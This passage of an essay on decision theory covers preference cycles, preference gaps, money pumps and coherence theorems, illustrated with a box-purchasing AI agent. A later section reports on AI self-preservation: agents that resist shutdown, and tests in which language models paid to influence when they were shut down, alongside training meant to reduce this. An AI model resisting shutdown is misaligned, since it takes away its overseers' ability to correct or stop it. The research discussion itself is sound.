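If both goals have nonzero weight, then $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$. Fixed weights therefore work when all the goals have the same discount factor, but not for every combination of goals with different discount factors.

Pitis solves this by letting each goal's weight shrink over time at its own rate. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, the same as they seemed the day before, so the agent sticks to its plan. The agent has to store one extra number per goal to track how far that goal's weight has changed. Standard reinforcement learning usually leaves these numbers out because it assumes that the reward depends only on the current situation and action.

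The drawback of this solution is that the importance of work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, reaching about 357 times its starting level after ten days. The agent's preferences on the first day therefore effectively determine everything that follows. Pitis considers this unattractive when preferences change, or when an agent serves several generations of people, and suggests letting the old weights gradually fade. In one example, the agent slowly comes to value a day of play every ten days. With moderate fading, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the agent's first-day preferences, this plan has a value of 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.20.

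The same difficulty arises when an agent serves several people. Pitis mentions a household robot that works for a married couple, who may not be equally patient.

### Pooled human preferences

Companies often train language models by asking people to compare pairs of responses. The companies use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If the raters disagree, their combined preferences can form a cycle even if no individual rater's preferences do.

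Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, just as the three criteria ranked the delivery plans. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The usual reward model predicts that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores. To get a chance of two thirds, $r(A)$ must be higher than $r(B)$ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. By the same calculation, $r(B)$ must be higher than $r(C)$ by 0.69, and $r(C)$ higher than $r(A)$ by 0.69, which is impossible. The best the model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict an even split on every pair. This would be a coherent ranking, but it would misdescribe what the raters said.

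Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that a reward model can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also show that when at least three raters have rankings drawn at random from a fairly general model, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 100% as the number of responses grows.

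This may be a smaller problem in practice than it sounds. A single cycle among thousands of responses is a small defect, and a reward model could still predict most comparisons well. Real raters may also disagree in more orderly ways than the random model assumes. For instance, if raters differ only in their favourite response length, and each likes a response less the further it is from that length, a result by the economist Duncan Black implies that the majority preferences contain no cycle.

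Developers can also do without a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback, a method introduced by Google DeepMind, predicts how often people prefer one response to another and trains a model to do well against a rival model in these comparisons. With the three raters above, the best strategy is to give each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the method mixes responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. A language model trained fully on a reward model tends to give a single response, which can leave minority preferences unrepresented.

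### Telling a trade-off from a cycle

If the purchasing agent pays extra for speed one day and accepts a slow delivery the next, a manager can't tell from those two orders whether the agent is trading off its goals sensibly. The following procedure can usually show whether it is.

1. Offer the agent every pair of plans many times, changing the order in which they appear but keeping the instructions and circumstances the same. Don't let it see its earlier choices.
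2. Work out how often it picks each plan, and set aside pairs where it is close to an even split, since these may be ties.
3. Draw an arrow for each majority choice and look for a cycle by removing the plans that no arrow leaves. If there is no cycle, a single ranking fits the majority choices, however much of one goal they give up for another.
4. For each group of three plans, add up the shares of choices around the loop, in each direction. If the total is above 2 by more than chance would explain, no mixture of rankings accounts for the choices. Check this even if step 3 found no cycle.
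5. If there is a cycle but the total is 2 or less, the agent may be switching between rankings. Look for something that varied between trials, such as the wording of the request, and repeat the test with it held fixed. If the cycle disappears, the agent's weights depend on that feature.
6. If the cycle remains, change the scores. If the agent's choice flips once a difference in cost passes a certain size, it is probably ignoring small differences. If the size never matters, it may be counting criteria.
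7. When the plans unfold over time, ask the agent for its choice in advance and again when the time comes. A reversal without any new information suggests that its goals fade at different rates.

If the agent passes but the manager still dislikes its choices, the remedy is to change the weights. New weights won't help if the agent is counting criteria or ignoring small differences, because the fault lies in how it compares the plans. One remedy is for the company to have the agent record a score for each plan separately, before it sees the others, and then choose the plan with the highest score. Tversky suggested that people are more likely to judge options as wholes when they see them one at a time, and more likely to compare them point by point when they see one attribute at a time.

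## Options an agent does not rank: how a gap differs from a cycle

Fixed weights settle every conflict between an agent's goals, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose the company cares about the price of boxes and about safety at the factory that makes them, but can't decide exactly how to weigh one against the other. It tells its purchasing agent that one fewer safety violation a year is worth between \$50 and \$200 on the monthly bill. The agent prefers one supplier to another only if that supplier is better at every rate in this range.

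Supplier A charges \$500 a month and had two violations last year. Supplier B charges \$600 a month and had one. A is better if each violation counts as an extra \$50 a month, and B is better if each counts as an extra \$200 a month, so the agent prefers neither.

### The small-improvement test

Having no preference could simply mean that the agent is indifferent. To find out, we can improve one option slightly. Suppose A cuts its price to \$490, and call this offer A+. The agent prefers A+ to A, because it is the same supplier for less money. If the agent thought A and B equally good, it would also have to prefer A+ to B:

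$$u(A^+) > u(A) = u(B).$$

But B is still better than A+ if a violation counts as \$200, so the agent still has no preference between them. It therefore has a preference gap between A and B. A large enough change in A's price would give it a preference, since it would prefer A if A charged less than \$400 and B if A charged more than \$550.

The distinction between gaps and indifference matters in practice only if the two respond differently when an option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson points out that if we took a coherent agent and relabelled all its indifference as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit. He therefore counts an apparent gap as indifference if any slight worsening of an option would break it.

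*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that defenders of completeness often point out that people do choose in the end. But the purchasing agent might choose by tossing a coin, which wouldn't show that it ranks the suppliers or thinks them equally good. A tester should count only reliable choices as preferences. If the agent picks A over B about half the time, and A+ over B about half the time, but always picks A+ over A, it probably has a gap. The evidence is never perfect, because a very weak preference for A+ over B would also produce a nearly even split.

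*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Aumann, who called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Gaps can arise because an agent lacks time to compare two options or doesn't understand them well enough. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) describe some theories on which gaps can also arise when the evidence about an option is unclear. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield say that gaps are everywhere in ordinary life and complain that orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them.

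### Several rankings fit a gap, but none fits a cycle

We can rank the three offers for any rate in the company's range by adding the cost of the violations to the price. The lowest total is best.

| Value of avoiding a violation | A+ | A | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$50 | \$590 | \$600 | \$650 | A+, A, B |
| \$105 | \$700 | \$710 | \$705 | A+, B, A |
| \$200 | \$890 | \$900 | \$800 | B, A+, A |

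The agent's only strict preference here is for A+ over A. All three rankings put A+ above A, so the agent's strict preferences are compatible. If it instead preferred A+ to A, A to B and B to A+, no ranking would fit all three preferences, whatever the exchange rate.

None of the three rankings describes the agent completely, though. The first implies that the agent reliably chooses A+ over B, which it doesn't. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, calls such numbers a "weak" utility function. When the agent prefers one of two options, that option has the higher number, but the agent may also have no preference between options with different numbers.

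A tester who records only one choice from each pair could also mistake a gap for a cycle. The agent might choose B over A+ on Monday, A over B on Tuesday, and A+ over A on Wednesday. These choices are incompatible, although the agent's strict preferences are compatible. If the tester offered each pair repeatedly, only the choice of A+ over A would prove reliable.

### The money pump against gaps

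A broker can try to exploit those same arbitrary choices. Suppose the agent has a contract with A at \$490.

1. The broker offers B in exchange for A+. The agent has no preference, and happens to accept.
2. The broker offers A at \$500 in exchange for B. Again the agent has no preference and happens to accept.

The agent now pays \$10 a month more for the same supplier. It could have kept A+, so it has followed a dominated strategy. It would pay a small fee to get A+ back, and the broker could then start again.

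This pump is less reliable than the one against cycles, where the agent prefers every trade it accepts. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each offer, it has a one in two chance of keeping A+ and a one in four chance each of stopping at B or ending with A. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and considers it a poor way to make money, because the broker may only end up swapping B for A+. But the company would still be unhappy with a one in four chance of paying more for nothing.

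### Remembering what it turned down

To block the pump, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A+, it must refuse A and keep B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B. That is an advantage over cyclic preferences, where an agent that sticks to a plan has to refuse something it prefers.

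The rule never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Turning down X could therefore lead only to something worse, so the agent would not have turned it down.

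Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each step, the agent considers the plans that its preferences now allow and picks one that was not worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen assumes that no loop of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, which is also the test for compatible decisions when an agent is indifferent between some options. Under this assumption, the agent never follows a plan that is worse than another available one. The result holds under uncertainty. If the agent reasons backwards from its last choice, the result holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. Without the condition about earlier steps, an agent that reasons backwards can still end up with a dominated plan.

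The rule requires the agent to remember earlier orders. Without a record of them, it can't tell that A is worse than something it gave up, and the broker's two trades may work. The agent doesn't have to store every offer, since anything worse than A at \$500 is also worse than A at \$490. But two copies of the agent with different histories may treat the same offer differently, so a manager who sees only today's offers can't predict today's order.

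The rule can also be too rigid. Suppose that after the agent switches to B, inspectors find three more violations at B's factory. The agent now prefers A at \$500, but the rule, taken literally, would make it stay with B because it once turned down a lower price from A. The guarantees assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it knows which offers might come. A purchasing agent needs a way to set aside old refusals when the facts change.

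### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that trading A+ for B and then B for A is irrational, but he thinks the mistake is the first trade. By the time the broker offers A, the agent can no longer have A+. Gustafsson regards giving it up as a sunk cost, so he thinks only the options still available should matter. He concludes that the agent should refuse the first trade as a precaution, since it might lead to something worse than A+ and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A+.

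This precaution stops the simple pump but makes the agent vulnerable to another. Suppose it again has A at \$490, and the broker will make up to four offers, stopping if the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A at \$500 |
| 2 | A at \$510 |
| 3 | B at \$600 |
| 4 | B at \$610 |

The agent reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer, it has no preference between A at \$490 and B at \$610, so it might end up with either.
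- At the third, it can have B at \$600. Refusing might leave it with B at \$610, which is worse, and couldn't get it anything it prefers. As a precaution, it accepts.
- At the second, it is therefore choosing between A at \$510 and B at \$600, and might take either.
- At the first, it can have A at \$500. Refusing might leave it with A at \$510 and couldn't get it anything it prefers, so it accepts.

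The agent pays \$500, although it could have kept its \$490 contract by refusing every offer. This time it had no other rational choice, so the pump is forcing.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids this problem. If it reaches the fourth offer, it has already turned down B at \$600, so it won't accept B at \$610. It also won't accept A at \$510 after turning down A at \$500. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A at \$490 or B at \$600, so the agent has no reason to pay \$500 for A.

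The disagreement is over whether past offers may affect a present choice. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument would fail if rationality required an agent to follow a rule for breaking such ties, but he rejects such a requirement for the same reasons he rejects sticking to a plan. He may be right about what ideal rationality requires, but a developer who wants to prevent losses only needs the agent to follow the rule reliably.

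Gustafsson also argues that completeness is less demanding than it sounds. An agent doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers. It only needs a method for comparing options when necessary. The company could give its agent a method by choosing a single exchange rate, although it might not be able to defend that rate.

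A further problem arises when options involve chance, and memory does not help with it. Suppose supplier C charges \$700 and had no violations, and B charges \$610. A coin flip between A at \$500 and C at \$700 has an average price of \$600 and an average of one violation, so it beats B by \$10 at every exchange rate. An agent that compares averages will prefer the coin flip to B, even though it has no preference between A and B or between C and B. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that if an agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options, they can't satisfy both the independence axiom and a plausible condition that rules out cases like this. The paper proposes giving up independence.

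### An agent as a committee

Wentworth models an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can veto any trade. The purchasing agent's committee could have two members. The price member counts a violation as \$50 and ranks the offers A+, A, B. The safety member counts it as \$200 and ranks them B, A+, A. Both accept a move from A to A+. But the price member vetoes any move to B, and the safety member vetoes any move away from B, so the agent keeps whichever supplier it has.

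If there are finitely many options and an agent's preferences contain no cycle, some committee of this kind can reproduce them. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders refuse deals that leave them worse off by their own standards, so the market as a whole can have gaps in its preferences even if no trader does.

The committee never trades A+ for B, so the simple pump doesn't work on it, but it can miss improvements. Suppose it has A, and the broker will offer B for A and then A+ for B. The price member vetoes the first trade, so the committee keeps A when it could have had A+.

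Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members would gain by making a deal. Their example is pizza toppings, but the argument also applies to the suppliers. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with A or B, and the broker will make the two offers just described. If both members use their vetoes, the agent is equally likely to end with A or B.

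The price member could instead promise to allow the first trade if the safety member promises to toss a coin and allow the second trade if the coin lands heads. The agent would still end with B half the time, but the other half it would end with A+ instead of A. Each member would be \$5 a month better off on average, by its own exchange rate.

If the coin lands heads, the agent ranks A+ first, B second and A third, as it would with any exchange rate between \$100 and \$110. If it lands tails, the agent prefers both A+ and B to A, and we can treat A+ and B as a tie. Either way, a utility function now describes its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents have an incentive to close any gap that remains after a small improvement to one of the options.

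They also list weaknesses in the argument. The members must look ahead to make the deal, though they never do so when they trade, and members who expect different offers may not find terms that suit them both. Thornley builds on the first weakness. An agent that knows A+ is coming can accept B for that reason and keep its gaps, while an agent that doesn't know will never find out what it missed, so it has no reason to change. A designer or a training process might still close the gaps, but this would reduce missed bargains only if some bargains are more likely than others. If the next bargain is equally likely to require holding A or holding B, committing the agent to one of them leaves its chance of missing the bargain at one half.

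Repeated choices might close the gaps without a deal. An agent that has given up A+ for B must then refuse to swap B for A, so it will look as if it prefers B to A. Petersen replies that it is only carrying out a plan that it picked arbitrarily. For example, once a mule that can't rank hay and water starts walking toward one of them, we can predict where it will end up, but it might choose the other if it faced the same choice again. Unexpected offers can force the agent to treat some unranked pairs as if it ranked them, but Petersen proves that this has a limit. If the options fall into groups and the agent can compare options only within a group, its choice will always stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

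Wentworth was not persuaded that this solves the practical problem. Someone who relies on an agent's gap for safety cares how the agent behaves after it starts carrying out a plan, and by then it may act just like an agent without gaps.

### Do coherence theorems exist?

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that every agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, and that the results cited as "coherence theorems" show something else. Many writers on AI risk rely on these results to argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

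- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect a set of axioms to expected utility. They don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. They place no conditions on its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It shows, roughly, that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

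Thornley adds that Omohundro overlooks completeness when he tries to derive expected utility from avoiding losses. Gustafsson does argue for completeness, but his conclusion rests on debatable premises, such as that past offers are irrelevant. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, but his argument against cycles doesn't, so it would be unaffected if completeness failed.

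One critic replied that all theorems have assumptions and offered a simple coherence theorem. Suppose an agent assigns a price to every move from one state of the world to another, and no series of moves that ends where it began has a positive total price. Then if the agent would pay to move from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, it would not pay to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles. It assumes completeness, as the critic acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every move.

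By the end of the exchange, they agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption out of an informal summary. The critic also thought the bigger weakness in the argument for AI risk was the assumption that an AI will have goals at all. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, similarly suggests that the goals an advanced AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than how we model its decisions.

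Others doubt that gaps would make much difference to an AI's behaviour, because a tie-breaking rule would make the agent maximise a utility function. They may be right about small gaps. But the purchasing agent's gap covers every price for A from \$400 to \$550, so different ways of filling it could lead to very different orders.

### Why some researchers want gaps

Some AI safety researchers hope to use gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem by Thornley. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent shutdown, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,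 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends gaps.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested Thornley's idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length. They report that in tests where four language models could pay to influence when they were shut down, this training lowered the share of answers in which the models did so by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with conventional training.

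Thorstad objects that such agents will perform badly when a longer run would be more useful. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An agent trained in this way chooses randomly between the two lengths, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer game.

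## What counts as the same option, and whether coherence rules out any behaviour

The options in Thornley's shutdown proposal are whole courses of events, while those in most of the earlier examples were single things such as suppliers or jobs. Whether an agent is coherent can depend on what we treat as an option. Suppose an agent in San Francisco pays \$50 to go to San Jose, \$50 to go on to Berkeley, and \$50 to return to San Francisco. This is the circle of taxi rides from the money-pump argument, which Ngo (2019) revisits in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. If the options are cities, the agent has a preference cycle that has cost it \$150, but if they are ways to spend a day, it has simply chosen a \$150 tour of the bay over a day at home.

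People often make round trips. Someone may pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, as Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The passenger ends up back at the start with less money, but they got to visit Paris for a while, which is what they wanted.

We can excuse the box-buying agent in the same way. It picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose we treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different options, and do the same for B and C. There are now six options, and each appears in only one decision. The graph has three separate arrows and no cycle, so we can give each chosen option a 1 and each rejected option a 0. The agent now counts as coherent even though its behaviour hasn't changed, and its manager still can't tell which supplier is best.

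### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018) states the general problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and let $a$ be an action the agent could take next. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Over ten steps, the agent earns ten points by doing exactly what it does anyway, and it would lose at least one point by doing anything else. So it maximises this utility function, whatever it does. (If an agent could make its run last longer by departing from its usual behaviour, it might collect more points that way. We can fix this by giving it nothing after its first departure.)

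Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. All three maximise expected utility, but none of them seems to be trying to achieve anything. They need not be stupid, since the twitching robot, for example, might contain a very accurate model of the world that doesn't affect its movements.

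The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't exclude such agents. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and here an observer sees only definite actions with definite results. Transitivity still applies, but a whole history happens only once, so the observer can always satisfy it by ranking the history that happened above those that didn't.

An agent could still have cyclic preferences over whole histories. For example, it might prefer the tour of the bay to a day at home, a day at home to a day at the office, and a day at the office to the tour. This would be as incoherent as any other cycle, but we can't detect it by watching the agent live through a single history. We would have to know what it would choose in situations that never arise.

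Total indifference also fits any behaviour, just as it fits any set of purchases. This is true even if the options are cities, but the agent must then also be indifferent to losing \$150.

### Two definitions of coherent behaviour over time

The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, including its preferences about choices it will never face. To say that an AI system behaves coherently over several months, we need a definition that covers a series of actual choices, and Ngo considers two such definitions.

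On the first definition, the options are states of the whole world at one instant. The agent's behaviour is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the best prospects, counting the value of every state it expects to pass through. The round trip fails this test if the agent could have stayed in any of the cities. The agent would do at least as well by going once to whichever city has the highest value and staying there, and it would save the remaining fares.

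The second definition treats complete histories of the world as the options. The round trip now counts as coherent, but so does every other behaviour, as the example of the twitching robot shows. We therefore can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it is coherent in this sense.

Ngo also finds three problems with the first definition. One is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same values over time. A person's values might change because they decide they want to be a rock star, for example, or because they suffer brain damage. Ngo doesn't think this matters much for very capable AI, because an agent that is good at getting what it values has a strong reason to keep its values from changing.

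More importantly, the definition excludes sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether this has happened, because records of earlier readers may be missing or false. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Many moral rules also concern how a result comes about. If the company tells its purchasing agent never to bribe a supplier, a snapshot of cheap boxes in the warehouse doesn't show whether the agent obeyed.

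Finally, the world never returns to exactly the same state. When the agent gets back to San Francisco, it is older and remembers the trip, and the sun has moved. If these differences count, San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it are different options, so the first definition doesn't rule out any behaviour either.

In practice, people ignore small differences between options. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most people would call you inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing it. But no theorem specifies which differences to ignore. Ngo therefore suggests giving up formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour, and asking instead whether an agent pursues goals in the informal sense.

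Ngo later wrote in a note that he doubted these two definitions were useful but stood by the broad argument. The difficulty doesn't depend much on the details of the definitions. Coherence rules out no behaviour if we describe options in enough detail, but it rules out things people reasonably want if we leave out how the options came about.

### Which differences should count

Broome proposes that we should treat two outcomes as different only if the difference between them justifies preferring one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the Alps, he goes climbing, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

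Maurice could say that staying at home after turning down the Alps is different from staying at home after turning down Rome. On Broome's view, he may say this only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for that preference, there are two ways of staying at home, and Maurice's preferences don't form a cycle. Otherwise, staying at home is a single option and his preferences are cyclic.

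We can try the rule on the other examples.

| Example | Proposed difference | Does it justify a preference? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | The agent has seen the bay | Yes, if it likes the views | No cycle |
| Round trip | The agent is three hours older | No | Cycle |
| Box suppliers | Which supplier the agent turned down | Not normally | Cycle |
| Box suppliers | Whether every supplier has had an order this year | Yes, if the company wants all three to stay in business | Possibly no cycle |
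| Twitching robot | The exact order of the twitches | No | Shah's utility function is not allowed |

Broome's rule gives sensible answers for the travellers and the suppliers, but the twitching robot is a harder case. If nothing justifies preferring one series of twitches to another, the rule treats them all as the same option, and the robot can't go wrong whichever it picks. So the rule excludes the utility function that made the robot coherent, but it doesn't make the robot incoherent. We could criticise the robot only if its twitching used up something that mattered, such as its battery.

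The rule also makes coherence depend on which preferences are reasonable. Broome uses this against philosophers who say an agent may want anything as long as its preferences are consistent. He argues that if every preference is reasonable, any difference can make two options distinct, and consistency requires nothing. Two managers might also disagree about whether an agent is coherent because they disagree about which differences matter. This weakens the earlier idea that people with opposite views about the suppliers can agree that something is wrong with the agent's orders.

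The problem is easier when an agent works for someone. A company, for example, can list what it cares about, such as price, delivery date, quality and safety, and treat two offers as the same if they match on every item. It has to write the list before looking at the agent's choices, because afterwards anyone can remove a cycle in the agent's preferences by adding an item to the list.

We can also check whether a proposed description predicts anything. If the agent took the three rides because it wanted to tour the bay, it should be willing to buy a single \$150 ticket for the same tour. If it refuses, someone could reply that it likes buying its tickets one at a time. If it then refuses to buy three separate tickets on a rainy day, they could add the weather to the description. With each addition, the description explains one more choice but becomes less useful for predicting the next one.

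It can also be unclear what an agent's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a mouse looking for cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not go towards the cheese if it could eat it only later. A measure of how strongly the mouse pursues "cheese" depends on which of these we assume. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects how well a chosen model fits the animal or machine.

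The choice of description affects the result, but once the company has settled on its list, whether the agent's orders contain a cycle is a matter of fact. If the company has left out something important, it should change the list and run a new test.

### When only the destination matters

Wentworth accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, but doesn't think this makes coherence trivial. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers agents that care only about the state they end up in. For these agents, the values of earlier states must be consistent with one another, and coherence rules out some behaviour.

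Suppose a traveller has a few days before settling down. Each day it can stay where it is or take a bus. Buses run from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco, and they are free for now. Only the city where the traveller settles matters, and the values are 1 for San Francisco, 2 for San Jose and 3 for Berkeley.

| City | Value if the traveller settles there | Value with one day left | Value with two days left |
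|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| San Jose | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Berkeley | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With one day left, San Francisco is worth 2 because the traveller can still get to San Jose. With two days left, it is worth 3 because the traveller can get to Berkeley. In general, if $V_k(x)$ is the value of city $x$ with $k$ days left, then

$$V_k(x) = \max_{y} V_{k-1}(y),$$

where $y$ ranges over the cities the traveller can be in the next day, including $x$ itself. This is a simple case of what computer scientists call a Bellman equation.

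The equation must hold whatever the final cities are worth. Suppose we look inside a program and find that it values San Jose at 3 with one day left, but San Francisco at only 2 with two days left. The traveller could take the bus from San Francisco to San Jose, so San Francisco should be worth at least 3. We can tell that these values are inconsistent without knowing which city the program is trying to reach. Wentworth compares this to finding an error in a stored list of Fibonacci numbers, in which each number should be the sum of the two before it. If the list contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can tell there is an error without seeing the rest of the list.

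We can also find a conflict without looking inside the program. Suppose that with one day left, the traveller would take the bus from whichever city it was in. Then San Jose must be worth more than San Francisco, Berkeley more than San Jose, and San Francisco more than Berkeley. Wentworth gives the same argument with a cookie, a carrot and a pizza.

We could explain the cycle by saying that the traveller considers the three cities equally good. Wentworth considers two rules for ties. If an agent must choose at random between equally good options, a traveller that always takes the bus can't be indifferent. If it can break ties however it likes, the cycle forces the three cities to have the same value, but other places can still have different values. The agent would have to be indifferent to everything only if it had enough cycles covering enough of its options. Fares can also rule out indifference,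 because a traveller that cares about its final bank balance would not pay \$50 for a bus between cities it considers equally good.

How much we need to observe depends on the fares as well. If the buses are free, one full circuit doesn't prove that the traveller is incoherent, because it may only have wanted to be in San Francisco after three days. We need to know what it would do from each city with the same amount of time left. But if each ride costs \$50, one circuit is enough. The traveller ends up in San Francisco with \$150 less than if it had stayed there, and no agent that cares only about its final city and money, and prefers more money, would do that.

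These results depend on ignoring everything that happens before the end. If the agent can also receive rewards or penalties along the way, any set of stored values could be correct. In the example, a penalty of 1 for taking the first bus out of San Francisco would explain why the program gives San Francisco a value of 2. People often care about what happens along the way. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagines Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity throughout.

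We still have to decide which final states count as the same. If "San Francisco with memories of the trip" and "San Francisco without them" are different final states, then the \$150 may have been well spent. Wentworth's argument therefore shows that coherence rules out some behaviour once we have fixed a suitable description of the final states, but it doesn't tell us which description to use.

### The argument from avoidable loss

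Some writers predict that advanced AI will be coherent because incoherence is wasteful. Yudkowsky's version, which Ngo quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that violates the conditions for coherence does things that are worse than something else it could have done.
2. A strong and general enough process of optimisation will remove such losses when a better alternative is easy to find.
3. If humans can predict a violation, a better alternative must be easy to find.
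4. We should therefore not expect to be able to predict any violations by a sufficiently optimised agent.

The conclusion concerns how the agent appears to us, so the agent could still make mistakes too subtle for people to predict. Shah accepts that a powerful agent will appear coherent, but replies that this does not help predict its behaviour, because any behaviour appears coherent under some utility function.

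This reply works better against the theorems than against the argument about optimisation. A training process has its own measure of success, which doesn't include every strange utility function that could excuse a loss. If developers reward the purchasing agent for buying good boxes cheaply, then paying \$3 to go round the suppliers lowers its reward, and training will tend to discourage it, even if some utility function gives the highest score to going round in circles. We can use the argument to predict behaviour in this case, but only because we know what the developers reward.

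### Pressure towards coherence

Grace's first reply to Shah is that coherence can matter even if it makes no behaviour impossible. Every series of actions may be compatible with some utility function, but a process that makes agents more coherent could still make some behaviour much more common and other behaviour much rarer. It would be surprising if many agents ended up with a utility function that rewards one particular series of twitches.

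The second is that an agent can be incoherent even if its behaviour is not. Grace imagines an AI assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for \$5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to \$7 that adds morning classes, and then a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying \$6 for less than it could have had for \$5. If the assistant is actually driven by preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. This is true even if an observer could explain its choices with a utility function that values agreeing to things.

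Grace describes two parked cars, each with a couple in it, to show that what happens inside can matter. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second couple is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

This reply depends on identifying an AI system's preferences apart from its behaviour, and nobody has a very good way to do that. Grace admits that it isn't clear what should count as an internal preference. Researchers have tried training a second program to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this doesn't settle how to distinguish one goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. The gym example shows that the distinction makes sense, but it is easy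 to draw there because Grace tells us what the assistant wants.

Pressure towards coherence can lead an agent to change itself, lead its makers to change it, or let more coherent agents win out in competition. Grace expects agents that change under this pressure to end up close to where they started. For example, an agent willing to trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, with no fixed rate, is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. With a fixed rate, it would waste less and so pursue its original aims more effectively.

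AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists four conditions that an agent would have to meet, or something like them, before it changed itself:

- It can detect that its preferences are incoherent.
- It has a large enough chance of losing something to make the problem worth its attention.
- It treats the loss as a reason to become coherent.
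- It can change its own preferences.

The box-buying agent might meet none of these conditions. If it starts each order without a record of the others, it can't see the cycle. It may never meet a broker, and a loss of \$3 is too small to matter much. It may not count the loss as a reason to change, since it preferred every trade that led to it. And it probably can't retrain itself. But the company could meet all the corresponding conditions, since it keeps records of the orders, wants its money back and can ask for a better agent. So in this case, outside pressure is more likely than the agent itself to remove the cycle.

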